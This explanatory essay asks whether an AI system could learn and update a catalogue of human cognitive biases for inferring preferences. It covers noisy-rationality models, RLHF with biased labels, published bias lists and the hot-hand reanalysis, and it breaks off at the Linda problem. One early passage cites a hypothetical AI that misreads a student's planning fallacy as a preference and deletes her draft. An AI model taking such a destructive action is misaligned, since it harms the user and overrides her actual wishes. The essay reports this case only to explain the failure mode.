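# How an AI system could learn and update a catalogue of human cognitive biases, and whether such a catalogue can be complete

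## What a cognitive bias is, and why an AI system would need a list of them

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement or choice from a stated norm, such as the laws of probability. Psychologists have been describing these departures since the early 1970s, and their lists now have dozens of entries. The lists are useful to people who build AI systems because many such systems infer what people want from what they do, or from which of two answers they prefer, and people often act in ways that do not get them what they want. A system that assumes every choice reflects what the person wants will mistake errors for preferences.

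*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long their own work takes, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, will infer that the student wanted to finish early. An observer who does not know this may infer that the student wanted to work late into the night, or to finish even later. Knowing about a different bias doesn't help much, because an observer who thinks the student gives too much weight to immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys the long nights in the moment. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that reasons this way and deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

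There is good evidence for the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. When people forecast their own work, they imagine how it will go and give little weight to how long earlier work took. Thirty-seven psychology students forecast that their senior theses would take 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. Their average forecast if everything went as badly as possible was 48.6 days, still less than the actual time.

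### Bias, heuristic and norm

The vocabulary comes largely from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which set out the research programme on "heuristics and biases". A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. In the paper's opening example, people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. The rule mostly works because distant objects look more blurred, but it makes things seem too far away in haze and too near in very clear air. Anyone who knows the rule and the weather can predict the direction of the error, and this predictability separates a bias from an ordinary slip.

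Tversky and Kahneman described three heuristics for judging probability: representativeness (judging by resemblance to the typical case), availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind) and anchoring (adjusting, usually too little, from a starting number). *Knowledge, behaviour, and policy* points out that this line of research never defined "heuristic" precisely, so the definition above is a working one.

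One of their problems illustrates all the parts of a cognitive bias. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys. Asked which hospital recorded more such days, 21 of 95 undergraduates chose the larger, 21 chose the smaller, and 53 said the numbers would be about the same. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples tend to stray further from 50%. If each birth is a fair coin toss, the smaller hospital would average about 55 such days a year and the larger about 25.

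The norm here is sampling theory, and the bias is neglect of sample size. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to representativeness. They argue that the same percentage of boys seems equally likely in either hospital because it resembles the general population equally well in both. More than half of the students chose the same wrong answer, whereas guessing would have spread their choices over all three answers.

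A norm is the standard against which a judgement or choice counts as an error, so what counts as a bias depends on which norm the researcher picks. The most permissive norm requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. Tversky and Kahneman thought this too weak. A gambler who rates tails as more likely after every run of heads can hold a consistent set of probabilities. But the gambler presumably also believes, as most people do, that past tosses don't affect the next one, and this contradicts the higher rating for tails. They therefore required that a person's probabilities be compatible with everything else the person believes, and conceded that no simple formal procedure can check this. This makes biases harder to detect automatically, because a program can easily test whether a set of answers obeys the laws of probability but cannot easily test whether it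 fits everything a person believes.

AI research does not supply a norm either, because the field has no unified definition of a rational agent (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023, *(Ir)rationality in AI*). A decision might count as rational because it resembles a human's, because it gets the best outcome, or because it gets a good outcome quickly. If researchers change the norm, entries can drop off the list of biases even though people's behavior has not changed.

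### Why random error cannot stand in for a bias

Shah and colleagues split behaviour into two components, a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome or state to represent how much a person wants it. The planner is the procedure, biases included, that the person uses to turn those wants into actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed actions, which requires assuming something about the planner.

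Assuming a perfect planner is hopeless, since a single slip contradicts it. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random but not systematic error. As a formula,

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value),

where β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Take two options, one worth 1 unit more than the other. With β at 0 the person picks the better one half the time. With β at 1 the share is 73%, with β at 3 it is 95%, and as β grows further it approaches 100%. No value of β from zero upwards ever brings it below half.

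This floor can lead an observer to infer the opposite of what a person prefers. Suppose a student chooses, for each paper, between starting four weeks ahead and starting six weeks ahead. Starting at six weeks is actually worth 1 unit more, because it avoids a missed deadline. But the student is sure that a paper takes two weeks, so he sees no gain in the earlier start and picks four weeks nine times out of ten. An observer who fits the formula with β at 1 can explain odds of nine to one only by concluding that the four-week start is worth about 2.2 units more (the natural logarithm of 9), when it is actually worth 1 unit less. Changing β changes the size of the observer's estimate but not its sign, and seeing more papers only makes the observer more confident in it.

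The word *noisy* also understates how competent the assumption takes people to be. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action correctly. The randomness enters only afterwards, when the person chooses an action, whereas the student's mistake is in the estimate.

Even when the observer already knows what the person wants, the formula predicts badly. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. Noisy rationality treats each day's choice as independent, so it still predicts route B for the fifth day. If these were the only two routes and B had a 73% chance each day, four days of A in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 190, yet the forecast for the fifth day would still be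 73% for B. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies (a policy is a rule that gives the person's action in each situation), so that four days of A count as evidence for a fifth.

The formula also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers tune a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested how systematic error in these comparisons affects training. They used simulated labels, not real annotators, and made the biased answer beat the correct one three times out of four. A 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before tuning and about 1.7% afterwards, with little difference whether they fixed β at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. When they instead lowered β for each comparison in which a second language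 model judged the preferred answer likely to be biased, the score rose to 67.6%.

This large effect depended on recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judging model identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judging model with 20 labelled examples of each named bias, so a list was already part of the method. Lowering β gives a suspect choice less weight but does not recover what the person wanted, so if every comparison on some topic were biased, there would be little left to learn from. To infer what the person wanted from a biased choice, a system needs to know the direction and size of the bias.

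### What an entry has to contain

A usable entry therefore needs more than a name and a one-line description. It also gives the bias's norm, the conditions in which it appears, its direction and size, and the people in whom researchers found it. For the planning fallacy, the norm is the time the task actually takes, the forecasts are too short, and one condition is that people are forecasting their own tasks. *Backward planning* adds that the error occurs even when people realise that similar tasks took longer before, and that researchers have documented underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

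A catalogue entry should record how much the size of a bias varies between people as well as its average, because the average alone would mislead an observer about many individuals. The thesis students took on average about 1.6 times as long as they had forecast, but about 30% of them finished within their forecast time. At the average ratio, the student who expected to finish a paper in two weeks would have taken about 23 days and still met a deadline a month away. Either that student was more optimistic than the average thesis writer or something else went wrong.

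A bias can appear under one condition of an experiment and not under another. Tversky and Kahneman report a study in which people estimated the probability that someone from a group of 100 professionals was an engineer. With no other information, they correctly used the base rate, the share of engineers in the group, and answered 70% when there were 70 engineers and 30% when there were 30. When they were also given a personality sketch with no relevant information, they answered 50% in both cases. A catalogue entry reading "people ignore base rates" would be wrong for the people who saw no sketch.

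### Three questions inside the word "complete"

Someone who asks whether a catalogue of biases can be complete may have any of three things in mind.

The simplest question about a catalogue of biases is whether it contains every bias people have. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* cites one inventory of 53, and the lists have kept growing, but the size of an inventory doesn't show whether any biases are missing. Shah and colleagues assume that human errors may look nothing like the examples they give, and say that if researchers knew all the biases in advance, it would clearly be better to use that knowledge.

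Another question is how much of the predictable variation in behaviour a model captures in a given set of tasks. This share is called predictive completeness. It excludes unpredictable variation because people are partly random. Suppose that in a set of two-way choices, guessing is right 50% of the time and the best possible forecast is right 80% of the time. A model that is right 74% of the time captures 24 of the 30 available percentage points, so its predictive completeness is 80%. The other 6 points are the residual, the predictable part that the model misses. Researchers can estimate predictive completeness, unlike the number of undiscovered biases, but only for tasks they have data on.

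A catalogue could also be called complete if its entries were enough to tell a mistake from a preference. A forecast can be accurate even if they aren't. Laidlaw and Dragan's model learns to expect the commuter on route A, but it starts from a known reward function, and it lumps together bias, muscle memory, limited computation and anything else that makes people repeat themselves. Without that reward function, we couldn't rule out that the commuter simply likes route A. Shah and colleagues cite a proof that no amount of behavioural data can separate wants from biases without further assumptions. This sense of "complete" matters most for a system that is supposed to help people. It does not follow from the other two, because the student's late start could be forecast perfectly and match an entry on an exhaustive list, and still be what the student wanted.

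Completeness in any of these senses is worth little if the entries do not last. An entry is stable if it holds across time, populations and tasks. Tversky and Kahneman's own evidence gives some reason to doubt that entries are stable. People with statistical training avoid elementary errors such as the gambler's fallacy but make similar ones in more complicated problems, so the population and the task both matter. In another of their experiments, one group named values for uncertain quantities, giving the truth a 10% chance of falling on a particular side of each value. It did so 24% of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group saw typical values from the first and stated the odds directly. Events to which they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so they were underconfident. The two questions were formally equivalent and concerned the same quantities,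 but the errors ran in opposite directions. A system that had learned "people are overconfident" from the first group would have corrected the second group the wrong way.

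## The published lists of biases and the attempts to shorten them

The longest public catalogue of human errors is Wikipedia's "List of cognitive biases", which now has about 240 entries. Volunteers maintain it, and anyone can add to it. A typical entry has a name, a one-sentence definition and a reference. The definition usually gives the direction of the error, but few entries give its size, the conditions in which it appears or the people in whom researchers found it. An AI system would need these details to correct for most of the errors on the list.

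### How entries get onto the lists

In September 2016 Buster Benson, a product manager at the software company Slack, published a "cheat sheet" to make Wikipedia's list easier to remember. As Skeptical Science's *Cognitive Bias* recounts, he started with 175 biases, removed duplicates, grouped those that resembled or mirrored each other, and ended with about 20 mental strategies. According to RealKM's *Thinking is hard* (2016), he then arranged the strategies under four problems they help people solve: too much information, too little meaning, the need to act fast, and deciding what to remember. The designer John Manoogian (jm3) turned the scheme into a widely shared circular poster. His data file for the poster, *Cognitive Bias Codex*, has 189 entries.

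Benson grouped the biases by similarity and did not test whether those under one strategy share a cause. In a later version, *Cognitive Biases*, he sorts more than 200 biases under three problems and 13 strategies, and no longer counts memory as a separate problem.

Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues (2018) sorted biases more carefully in *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization*, because they wanted to know which ones might affect people reading charts. They also began with Wikipedia, whose list had 176 entries on 20 November 2017 and was by far the longest they could find. Most earlier classifications had 10 to 40. For each entry, they looked for a peer-reviewed paper that either reported an experiment on the bias or described someone else's in detail. They found no such paper for 21 entries and counted 13 duplicates (the two groups must overlap, since 151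 entries remained). They then added three biases from the research literature, for a total of 154.

Dimara and colleagues did not examine the experiments' design, statistics or effect sizes, so a bias's inclusion in the taxonomy means only that somebody published an experiment on it, which may not replicate.

They classified each bias by the task participants were doing when experimenters measured it, because psychologists do not agree on what causes most biases. Wikipedia's editors have since adopted the six main tasks. The right-hand column below gives a rough count of the current list.

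| Task | What people do | Example | Dimara and colleagues | Wikipedia now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Assess a quantity | Planning fallacy | 33 | 41 |
| Decision | Choose one of several options | Default effect | 33 | 47 |
| Hypothesis assessment | Judge whether a statement is true | Confirmation bias | 11 | 35 |
| Causal attribution | Explain behaviour or events | Self-serving bias | 12 | 36 |
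| Recall | Remember or recognise earlier material | Misinformation effect | 39 | 60 |
| Opinion reporting | State beliefs on political, moral or social issues | Bandwagon effect | 21 | 25 |
| Other | Various | Unit bias (eating a whole portion whatever its size) | 5 | none |

Dimara and colleagues divide each task into five sub-categories, which they call flavors. Association covers errors from links between pieces of information, and baseline covers errors from comparison with a starting point. Inertia is reluctance to change the current state, outcome is leaning toward an expected or desired result, and self-perspective is leaning toward one's own point of view. They say that they chose the flavors by intuition and put less weight on them than on the tasks.

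Sorting biases by task has a practical advantage for an AI system, which can usually see whether a person is estimating, choosing or remembering, but not which mental process is at work.

### Duplicates, opposites and entries that are not errors

The Codex lists the Forer effect and the Barnum effect separately, although both refer to people's tendency to accept a vague personality description of themselves as accurate. It also lists risk compensation and the Peltzman effect separately (both refer to people taking more risks when they feel safer), and it lists negativity bias twice. Dimara and colleagues removed duplicates when two names led to the same research, but kept both names when different papers had studied similar biases under different names. Their 154 is therefore a count of names in the literature, and the number of distinct biases may be much smaller.

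When a system uses the entries to correct people, overlap can lead it to correct the same error twice. The planning fallacy and the optimism bias both describe the error made by the thesis students, who took about 1.6 times as long as they had forecast. A system that treated the two biases as independent and multiplied the forecast by 1.6 for each would predict more than two and a half times the forecast.

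Opposite entries cause a different problem. Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and pessimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of bad ones. Wikipedia lists both under estimation. Benson used them as an example of biases that belong together, yet the Codex puts optimism bias under the need to act fast and pessimism bias under too little meaning. Without conditions for when each bias occurs, the pair can explain any mistaken forecast but can't predict any. The better-than-average and worse-than-average effects could be a more useful pair, because the entry for the second includes the condition that it appears on difficult tasks.

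Some entries are not errors. The Codex includes Occam's razor, which is advice to prefer simpler explanations, and the "magic number 7±2", an old estimate of how many items a person can hold in short-term memory. Wikipedia includes the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread their study over time. Remembering better after spaced practice does not depart from any norm. The psychologist Rüdiger Pohl's definition, which Dimara and colleagues quote, would exclude such cases because it requires a reliable deviation from reality.

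Other entries are errors only under a norm that some researchers reject. Dimara and colleagues also describe students who compared the populations of foreign cities better than those of cities in their own country, because they could use the heuristic that a city they had never heard of was small. *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025) argues that visualization researchers have concentrated on biases and may have missed ways in which people's decisions are well adapted to uncertainty. Researchers also dispute the hot-hand fallacy and loss aversion, which are both on Wikipedia's list.

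### Why new tasks and technologies add entries

Cleaning up the lists would shorten them, but they would still grow. A heuristic works only while its cue is a reliable guide to the truth, as blur is to distance in ordinary weather. Each task in which the cue misleads people produces its own error, and researchers tend to name each error separately. The representativeness heuristic alone accounts for the neglect of sample size in the hospital problem, the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than "bank teller" because the fuller description resembles the woman they have just read about. If ten heuristics each produced a different error in each of 20 tasks, the list would have 200 entries, and a 21st task could add ten more without any change in the human mind.

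Many of the new tasks come from technology. Wikipedia's list includes automation bias (excessive reliance on automated systems), the Google effect (forgetting what a search engine can easily find) and form function attribution bias (misjudging what a robot can do from how it looks). None of these could have been on a list in 1900. It is harder to settle whether they are new biases or old ones in new surroundings. For example, people may always have remembered less of what they could look up, and search engines may only have increased how much they can look up.

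Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied one such change, the arrival of large language models (LLMs) in programming. They watched seven students and seven professional developers think aloud while working for an hour each on their own projects, then surveyed 22 other developers. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model, and labelled each action with any biases they recognised in it. They first used ten categories from an earlier study of programmers without language models. Those categories poorly explained which actions developers later undid, so the researchers built a taxonomy of 90 biases in 15 categories.

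Zhou and colleagues drew all 90 of their biases from published lists. They combined Wikipedia's list, as of February 2024, with 37 biases from a review of software engineering research, for a total of 239 entries. They removed eight duplicates, one entry with contradictory definitions, and 77 that seemed irrelevant to working with a language model, such as pareidolia (seeing faces in clouds). A researcher and a cognitive psychologist then reviewed the remaining 153. They accepted 90 as cognitive biases and reclassified 63 as heuristics, logical fallacies or other effects.

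Zhou and colleagues also checked whether their starting list was complete. Every bias in forty recent papers was already on it, and the psychologist confirmed that none was missing. This is decent evidence that Wikipedia's editors keep up with the literature, but the check could not detect biases that no researcher has named.

The longer taxonomy covered only slightly more behaviour. The researchers could assign a bias to 47.1% of all actions with the ten old categories and to 48.8% with the 15 new ones. The labels were more common when a developer was using a language model (56.4% of actions) than when not (about 44%), but a label is weak evidence of a mistake. One category, humanization, included saying "thank you" to the chatbot. Developers later undid or discarded 29.8% of the labelled actions that involved a model, against 29.5% of all actions that involved one. Fixation, or sticking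 to a first assumption, was a better warning sign, since developers reversed 43.4% of the actions with that label.

The study therefore supports a modest version of the argument from new environments. For most programmers, tidy and plausible code used to be a fair sign that its writer was competent. A language model can write tidy code that doesn't work, and Zhou and colleagues warn that its speed and fluency can create an illusion of correctness. A list of bias names might not need a new entry for this, but a catalogue that records when biases occur and how large they are would, because the old measurements came from people judging code written by other people.

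### Three attempts to find common causes

If a few causes produced all these errors, a system could learn the causes and predict the errors from them, including errors in tasks that nobody has studied. Psychologists have tried several ways of tracing the errors to a few causes.

Martin Hilbert's *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases* (2012) derives eight biases from random noise in memory. It seems odd that random noise could produce a systematic error, but a small example shows how. Suppose a person has learnt the chances of many events. A third of the events have a 10% chance, a third 50% and a third 90%. When the person tries to recall a chance, memory returns the right figure 80% of the time and each of the two wrong figures 10% of the time. For the events with a 90% chance, the average answer is

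0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 78%.

The same calculation gives an average answer of 22% for events with a 10% chance. Memory errors can only lower a remembered 90% and raise a remembered 10%, so the answers are too moderate at both ends, a pattern psychologists call conservatism.

The same answers can also look too extreme. Of all the times the person says 90%, the event has a 90% chance in 80% of cases, a 50% chance in 10%, and a 10% chance in the remaining 10%. The events therefore happen only 78% of the time, and the person seems overconfident. Wikipedia's list has separate entries for conservatism and overconfidence, but here both come from the same set of memories, sorted in two ways.

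Noise could explain why Tversky and Kahneman found that people were overconfident when they named values for uncertain quantities but underconfident when they stated the odds for values fixed in advance. It would push both results in the observed directions. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by anchoring, and we cannot tell from these averages which explanation is right.

Hilbert's noise also differs from the noise in the Boltzmann formula, which enters only when the person chooses. Hilbert's noise enters earlier, while the person is forming the estimate, so it can shift the average answer.

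Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose that biases have a common cause in a few basic beliefs, because people notice, interpret and remember information in ways that fit those beliefs. The six beliefs they list include "I am good" and "I make correct assessments of the world". They use the first to explain both the better-than-average effect and the self-serving bias, in which people take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. On this view, the two biases differ mainly in whether researchers ask people to rate themselves or to explain a result. They use the second to explain the bias blind spot, because someone who believes they see the world correctly will also believe they are less biased than people who disagree.

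The proposal can be tested. If belief-consistent processing drives all these biases, an exercise that interrupts it, such as asking people to consider why the opposite might be true, should weaken several of them at once. Oeberst and Imhoff put the framework forward for discussion and did not run that test across the whole set. The list of beliefs might also grow as the list of biases did, and the framework shortens the catalogue only as long as each belief explains several biases.

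Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, start from the cost of thinking. They define the best strategy for a person as the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort,

where the choice is limited to strategies that a human brain can carry out. A strategy that is best in this sense can still make predictable errors. Suppose that someone starts from an anchor 40 units away from the right answer, that each adjustment halves the remaining distance, and that each adjustment costs as much as 6 units of error. The first adjustment removes 20 units and the second removes 10. The third would remove only 5, which is less than it costs, so the person should stop 10 units short, on the side of the anchor. If an adjustment cost only 2 units, the person should make four of them and stop 2.5 units short.

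Anchoring should therefore shrink when the penalty for taking time is small or the penalty for errors is large. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* by varying the two penalties separately in an estimation task. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher, and more when the error penalty was higher. This is about the best support any of the three accounts has, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and the bias moved as predicted. A good catalogue entry for anchoring would need to say how the bias varies with time pressure and stakes, since a single average size would be wrong both for a person in a hurry and for a person with a lot at stake.

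### Whether the same people have the same biases

Biases that share a cause should be correlated across people. For example, if one weakness produced both anchoring and overconfidence, and some people had more of it than others, the people who anchored most should also be the most overconfident. Researchers look for such patterns with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding how few underlying dimensions could account for the correlations among many test scores.

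Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, tested 243 undergraduates for seven biases: anchoring, belief bias, overconfidence, hindsight bias, base-rate neglect, outcome bias and the sunk-cost effect. All seven appeared in the group as a whole, but the correlations between them were low, and the researchers concluded that there is no general factor of rationality.

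Poor measurement can hide a correlation, and many earlier studies measured each bias with a single question. But the students' scores were fairly consistent, with a reliability above 0.7 for every bias except hindsight. Two tests with a reliability of 0.7 would correlate at about 0.7 if they measured exactly the same thing, so an observed correlation of 0.1 would imply a true one of only about 0.14.

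*Dimensions of Decision-Making* (Ceschi, Costantini and colleagues, 2019) used a wider set of tasks and found three dimensions. One reflected gaps in knowledge of things like probability, another biases in valuing outcomes, and the third anchoring and adjustment. General intelligence isn't a common factor behind the biases either. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Keith Stanovich and Richard West, 2008) found that many well-known biases had little or no relation to students' cognitive ability.

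Low correlations between biases are evidence against the view that some people are generally biased and others generally rational. They do not rule out a common cause, because a cause that is equally strong in everyone would produce no differences between people to correlate. A system that learns about individuals would have to estimate most biases separately, because it could infer little from someone's heavy anchoring about whether the same person neglects base rates.

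### How much of the list the reductions cover

Hilbert covers eight biases, and Oeberst and Imhoff cover fewer than twenty. Even with no overlap, together they would cover little more than a tenth of Wikipedia's 240 entries. The fraction is rough because many of the 240 are duplicates or aren't errors, but the two accounts leave out some of the best-established entries. One is the framing effect, in which people respond differently to a medical programme when it is described by lives saved rather than by deaths. Hilbert's random slips of memory don't explain why people would favour one description, and none of Oeberst and Imhoff's six beliefs is about descriptions.

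Neither Hilbert nor Oeberst and Imhoff claimed to account for the whole list. Hilbert writes of "at least" eight biases, and Oeberst and Imhoff of a set. Lieder and Griffiths's approach could cover more, since almost any mental process takes time or effort, but it has a different weakness. Anyone who can choose how much time or effort to assume after seeing the error can make nearly any error look optimal. Gigerenzer made a similar complaint about Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics, which he considered too vague to refute. Lieder and Griffiths answer that a modeller has to specify the task and the mind's limits, derive the best strategy, and then test its predictions against behaviour and revise the model. The anchoring experiments meet that standard. Each further bias would need its own model and test, so for most of the list this work remains to be done.

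The accounts can disagree where they overlap. Hilbert explains people's tendency to rate themselves above others by noisy memory, while Oeberst and Imhoff explain it by the belief "I am good". Suppose everyone scores 90% on an easy test, and a person knows their own score but must judge other people's from the noisy memory in the earlier example. The person will estimate the others' scores at 78% on average and feel superior. On a hard test where everyone scores 10%, the person will estimate 22% and feel inferior, which is the worse-than-average effect. The belief "I am good" predicts only the first result. A system that had learned only the belief would lower everyone's self-ratings, including those on hard tests, which are already too low.

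## The hot hand: a listed error that was partly the researchers' own

Basketball players, coaches and fans widely believe that a player who has just made several shots has a "hot hand" and is more likely to make the next one. For about thirty years most psychologists and economists considered this belief a mistake, and the hot-hand fallacy became a standard entry on lists of biases. Then two economists showed that the main evidence for the fallacy contained a statistical error.

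### The original study

In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky looked for streaks in field goals by nine Philadelphia 76ers, free throws by nine Boston Celtics, and a shooting experiment with 26 members of Cornell University's teams. The experiment mattered most, because in a game the other team can guard a player more closely after he scores. Each Cornell player shot from a distance at which he or she made about half the shots, and moved after every shot. All but three players took 100 shots.

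Gilovich and colleagues calculated each player's shooting percentage after at least three hits in a row and after at least three misses in a row. The averages were 49% and 45%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet 91% of the 100 fans they surveyed believed in the hot hand. On average, the fans expected a 50% shooter to make 61% of shots just after a hit and 42% just after a miss. The researchers concluded that the belief was a "cognitive illusion". They argued that people expect even short random sequences to alternate often, so an ordinary run of hits looks like proof that something has changed.

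According to *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019), this was the academic consensus for three decades and became central evidence for economic models in which people read too much into small samples.

### Three flips of a fair coin

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that the comparison is biased against finding streaks. In their simplest example, someone flips a fair coin three times and, whenever a flip lands heads, records the next flip. What share of the recorded flips should be heads? There are eight equally likely sequences:

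| Sequence | Recorded flips | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average over the six sequences with a recorded flip is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42%, although the coin has no memory. Four of the eight recorded flips in the table are heads, so nothing is wrong with the coin. The shortfall comes from giving every sequence equal weight. HHT and HHH contain three of the four recorded heads and have two recorded flips each, but they count no more than HTT, which has one.

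Gilovich and colleagues did the same thing when they calculated a percentage for each player and averaged the percentages. Adding players would not have helped, since the average over a million three-flip sequences would just be closer to 5/12. Longer sequences do help. *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic* (2024) gives a formula for the expected share of hits after a single hit, when a player takes n shots and makes each with probability p:

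p / (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)) − (1 − p) / (n − 1).

When p is 1/2 and n is 3, this is 2/3 − 1/4, or 5/12 again. When n is 100, it is 49.5%, and the difference from 50% is small enough to ignore.

The bias is much larger for longer streaks. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, will on average shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Gilovich and colleagues had expected no difference from such a player. The players they observed shot 4 points better after three hits, which is 12 points more than chance would give.

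Miller and Sanjurjo also report that nearly all the researchers and students they asked expected the share in the coin example to be one half. Their correction weakens one entry in the catalogue and suggests adding another, for an error about short sequences that people trained in statistics also make.

### What the corrected data show

When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias player by player, the average gap between shooting percentages after three hits and after three misses rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. (The first figure is 3 rather than 4 because one player never made three in a row and was excluded.) Nineteen of the 25 remaining players shot better after hits. For comparison, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) in 2015–16 was 12 points.

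Other experiments give similar results. A 2013 replication with Olympic players found a gap of −2 points, but each player took only 40 shots, and the bias in sequences that short is about −20 points, so the corrected gap is +18. The corrected gap is +8 in 28 years of the NBA's three-point contest, and +7 and +4 in two further experiments. Two replications had seemed to confirm the 1985 result because they used the same biased comparison.

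*The original hot hand preprint* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, complains that the original team tried to minimise their error instead of simply conceding it.

Ritzwoller and Romano then reanalysed the Cornell data with permutation tests. A permutation test shuffles a player's own hits and misses many times and counts how often the shuffled sequences look as streaky as the real one. The bias affects the shuffled and real sequences equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a survey of such methods, uses the hot hand as an example. For all the players together, the tests rejected pure chance for streaks of two and three, but not for streaks of one or four.

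Most of this evidence came from one man, listed in the data as Shooter 109, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. Without him, only one of Ritzwoller and Romano's eight joint tests was still significant. The Cornell players took about 2,500 shots, too few to tell whether the others had a hot hand. Suppose that half of all players shoot about 54% after a hit and 46% after a miss, and the rest always shoot 50%. Ritzwoller and Romano consider this a generous guess at how streaky real players are. By their formula, researchers would need about 4,300 shots for an 80% chance of detecting this pattern, or about 17,000 if a player's accuracy changed only after three hits or misses in a row.

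Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed and mostly shows smaller effects. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) describes a 2010 study by Jeremy Arkes of a full season of NBA free throws, in which making the first throw raised the chance of making the second by 2 to 3 percentage points. *How to build your latent Markov model* (2024) fitted a model of slowly changing form to penalty throws in handball and found signs of a hot hand, but calls the overall evidence mixed. In *From streaks to synergies* (2026), Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues studied six NBA seasons and found that teams won six games in a row about 15% more often than in shuffled results. These are team streaks, though, and an easy run of opponents or a star's return from injury could produce them.

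Some players probably have a hot hand some of the time. It is still unclear how many do and how large the effect usually is.

### Whether people overestimate streaks

The catalogue could keep a narrower version of the entry if people believe the hot hand is stronger than it is. The fans in 1985 seem to have exaggerated it. They expected a player's chance of scoring to be 19 percentage points higher after a hit than after a miss, while the Cornell data show no significant effect after a single shot. But the fans were asked about an imaginary player, and Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that none of the available estimates of belief can be compared directly with measurements of shooting.

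Miller and Sanjurjo have some evidence that people can detect a hot hand. In the 1985 study, players bet on whether shots would go in, and Gilovich and colleagues found no skill when they tested each bettor separately. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets, shooters' success rate was about 7 percentage points higher on shots that bettors had predicted they would make. In another experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each improved after three hits in a row. They had not seen the shooting, but their rankings correlated at 0.6 with the actual improvements. People can evidently notice a real effect and still overestimate it, so the narrower entry remains an open question.

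Wikipedia's list still defines the hot-hand fallacy as the belief that success in a random event makes further success more likely. That belief is wrong about coin flips, but applying the definition to basketball assumes that shots are random, which is the point in dispute.

### A good decision without a hot hand

Burns (2004), in *Heuristics as beliefs and as behaviors*, accepted the 1985 result and asked a different question, whether giving more shots to a player on a streak is a sensible thing for a team to do. A small example shows why it could be. Suppose a coach has two new players, one who makes 60% of shots and one who makes 40%, and doesn't know which is which. Neither ever gets hot or cold. The better player makes three in a row 21.6% of the time and the worse player 6.4% of the time. A player who has just made three in a row is therefore the better one with probability

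0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064) = 77%,

and will make the next shot about 55% of the time, against 50% for a player chosen at random. The coach should pass to the player on the streak even though every shot is independent.

A coach who believes in the hot hand here is wrong if the norm is a correct belief about whether one shot affects the next, but is doing well if the norm is scoring points. An AI system that watched only the passes could not tell whether the coach held the false belief.

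### Gigerenzer and the Linda problem

Burns took this approach partly from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who has argued since the early 1990s that many apparent biases result from the norm researchers chose for judging answers. His best-known example is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used to demonstrate the conjunction fallacy. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They are then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper, 85% of one group of students chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

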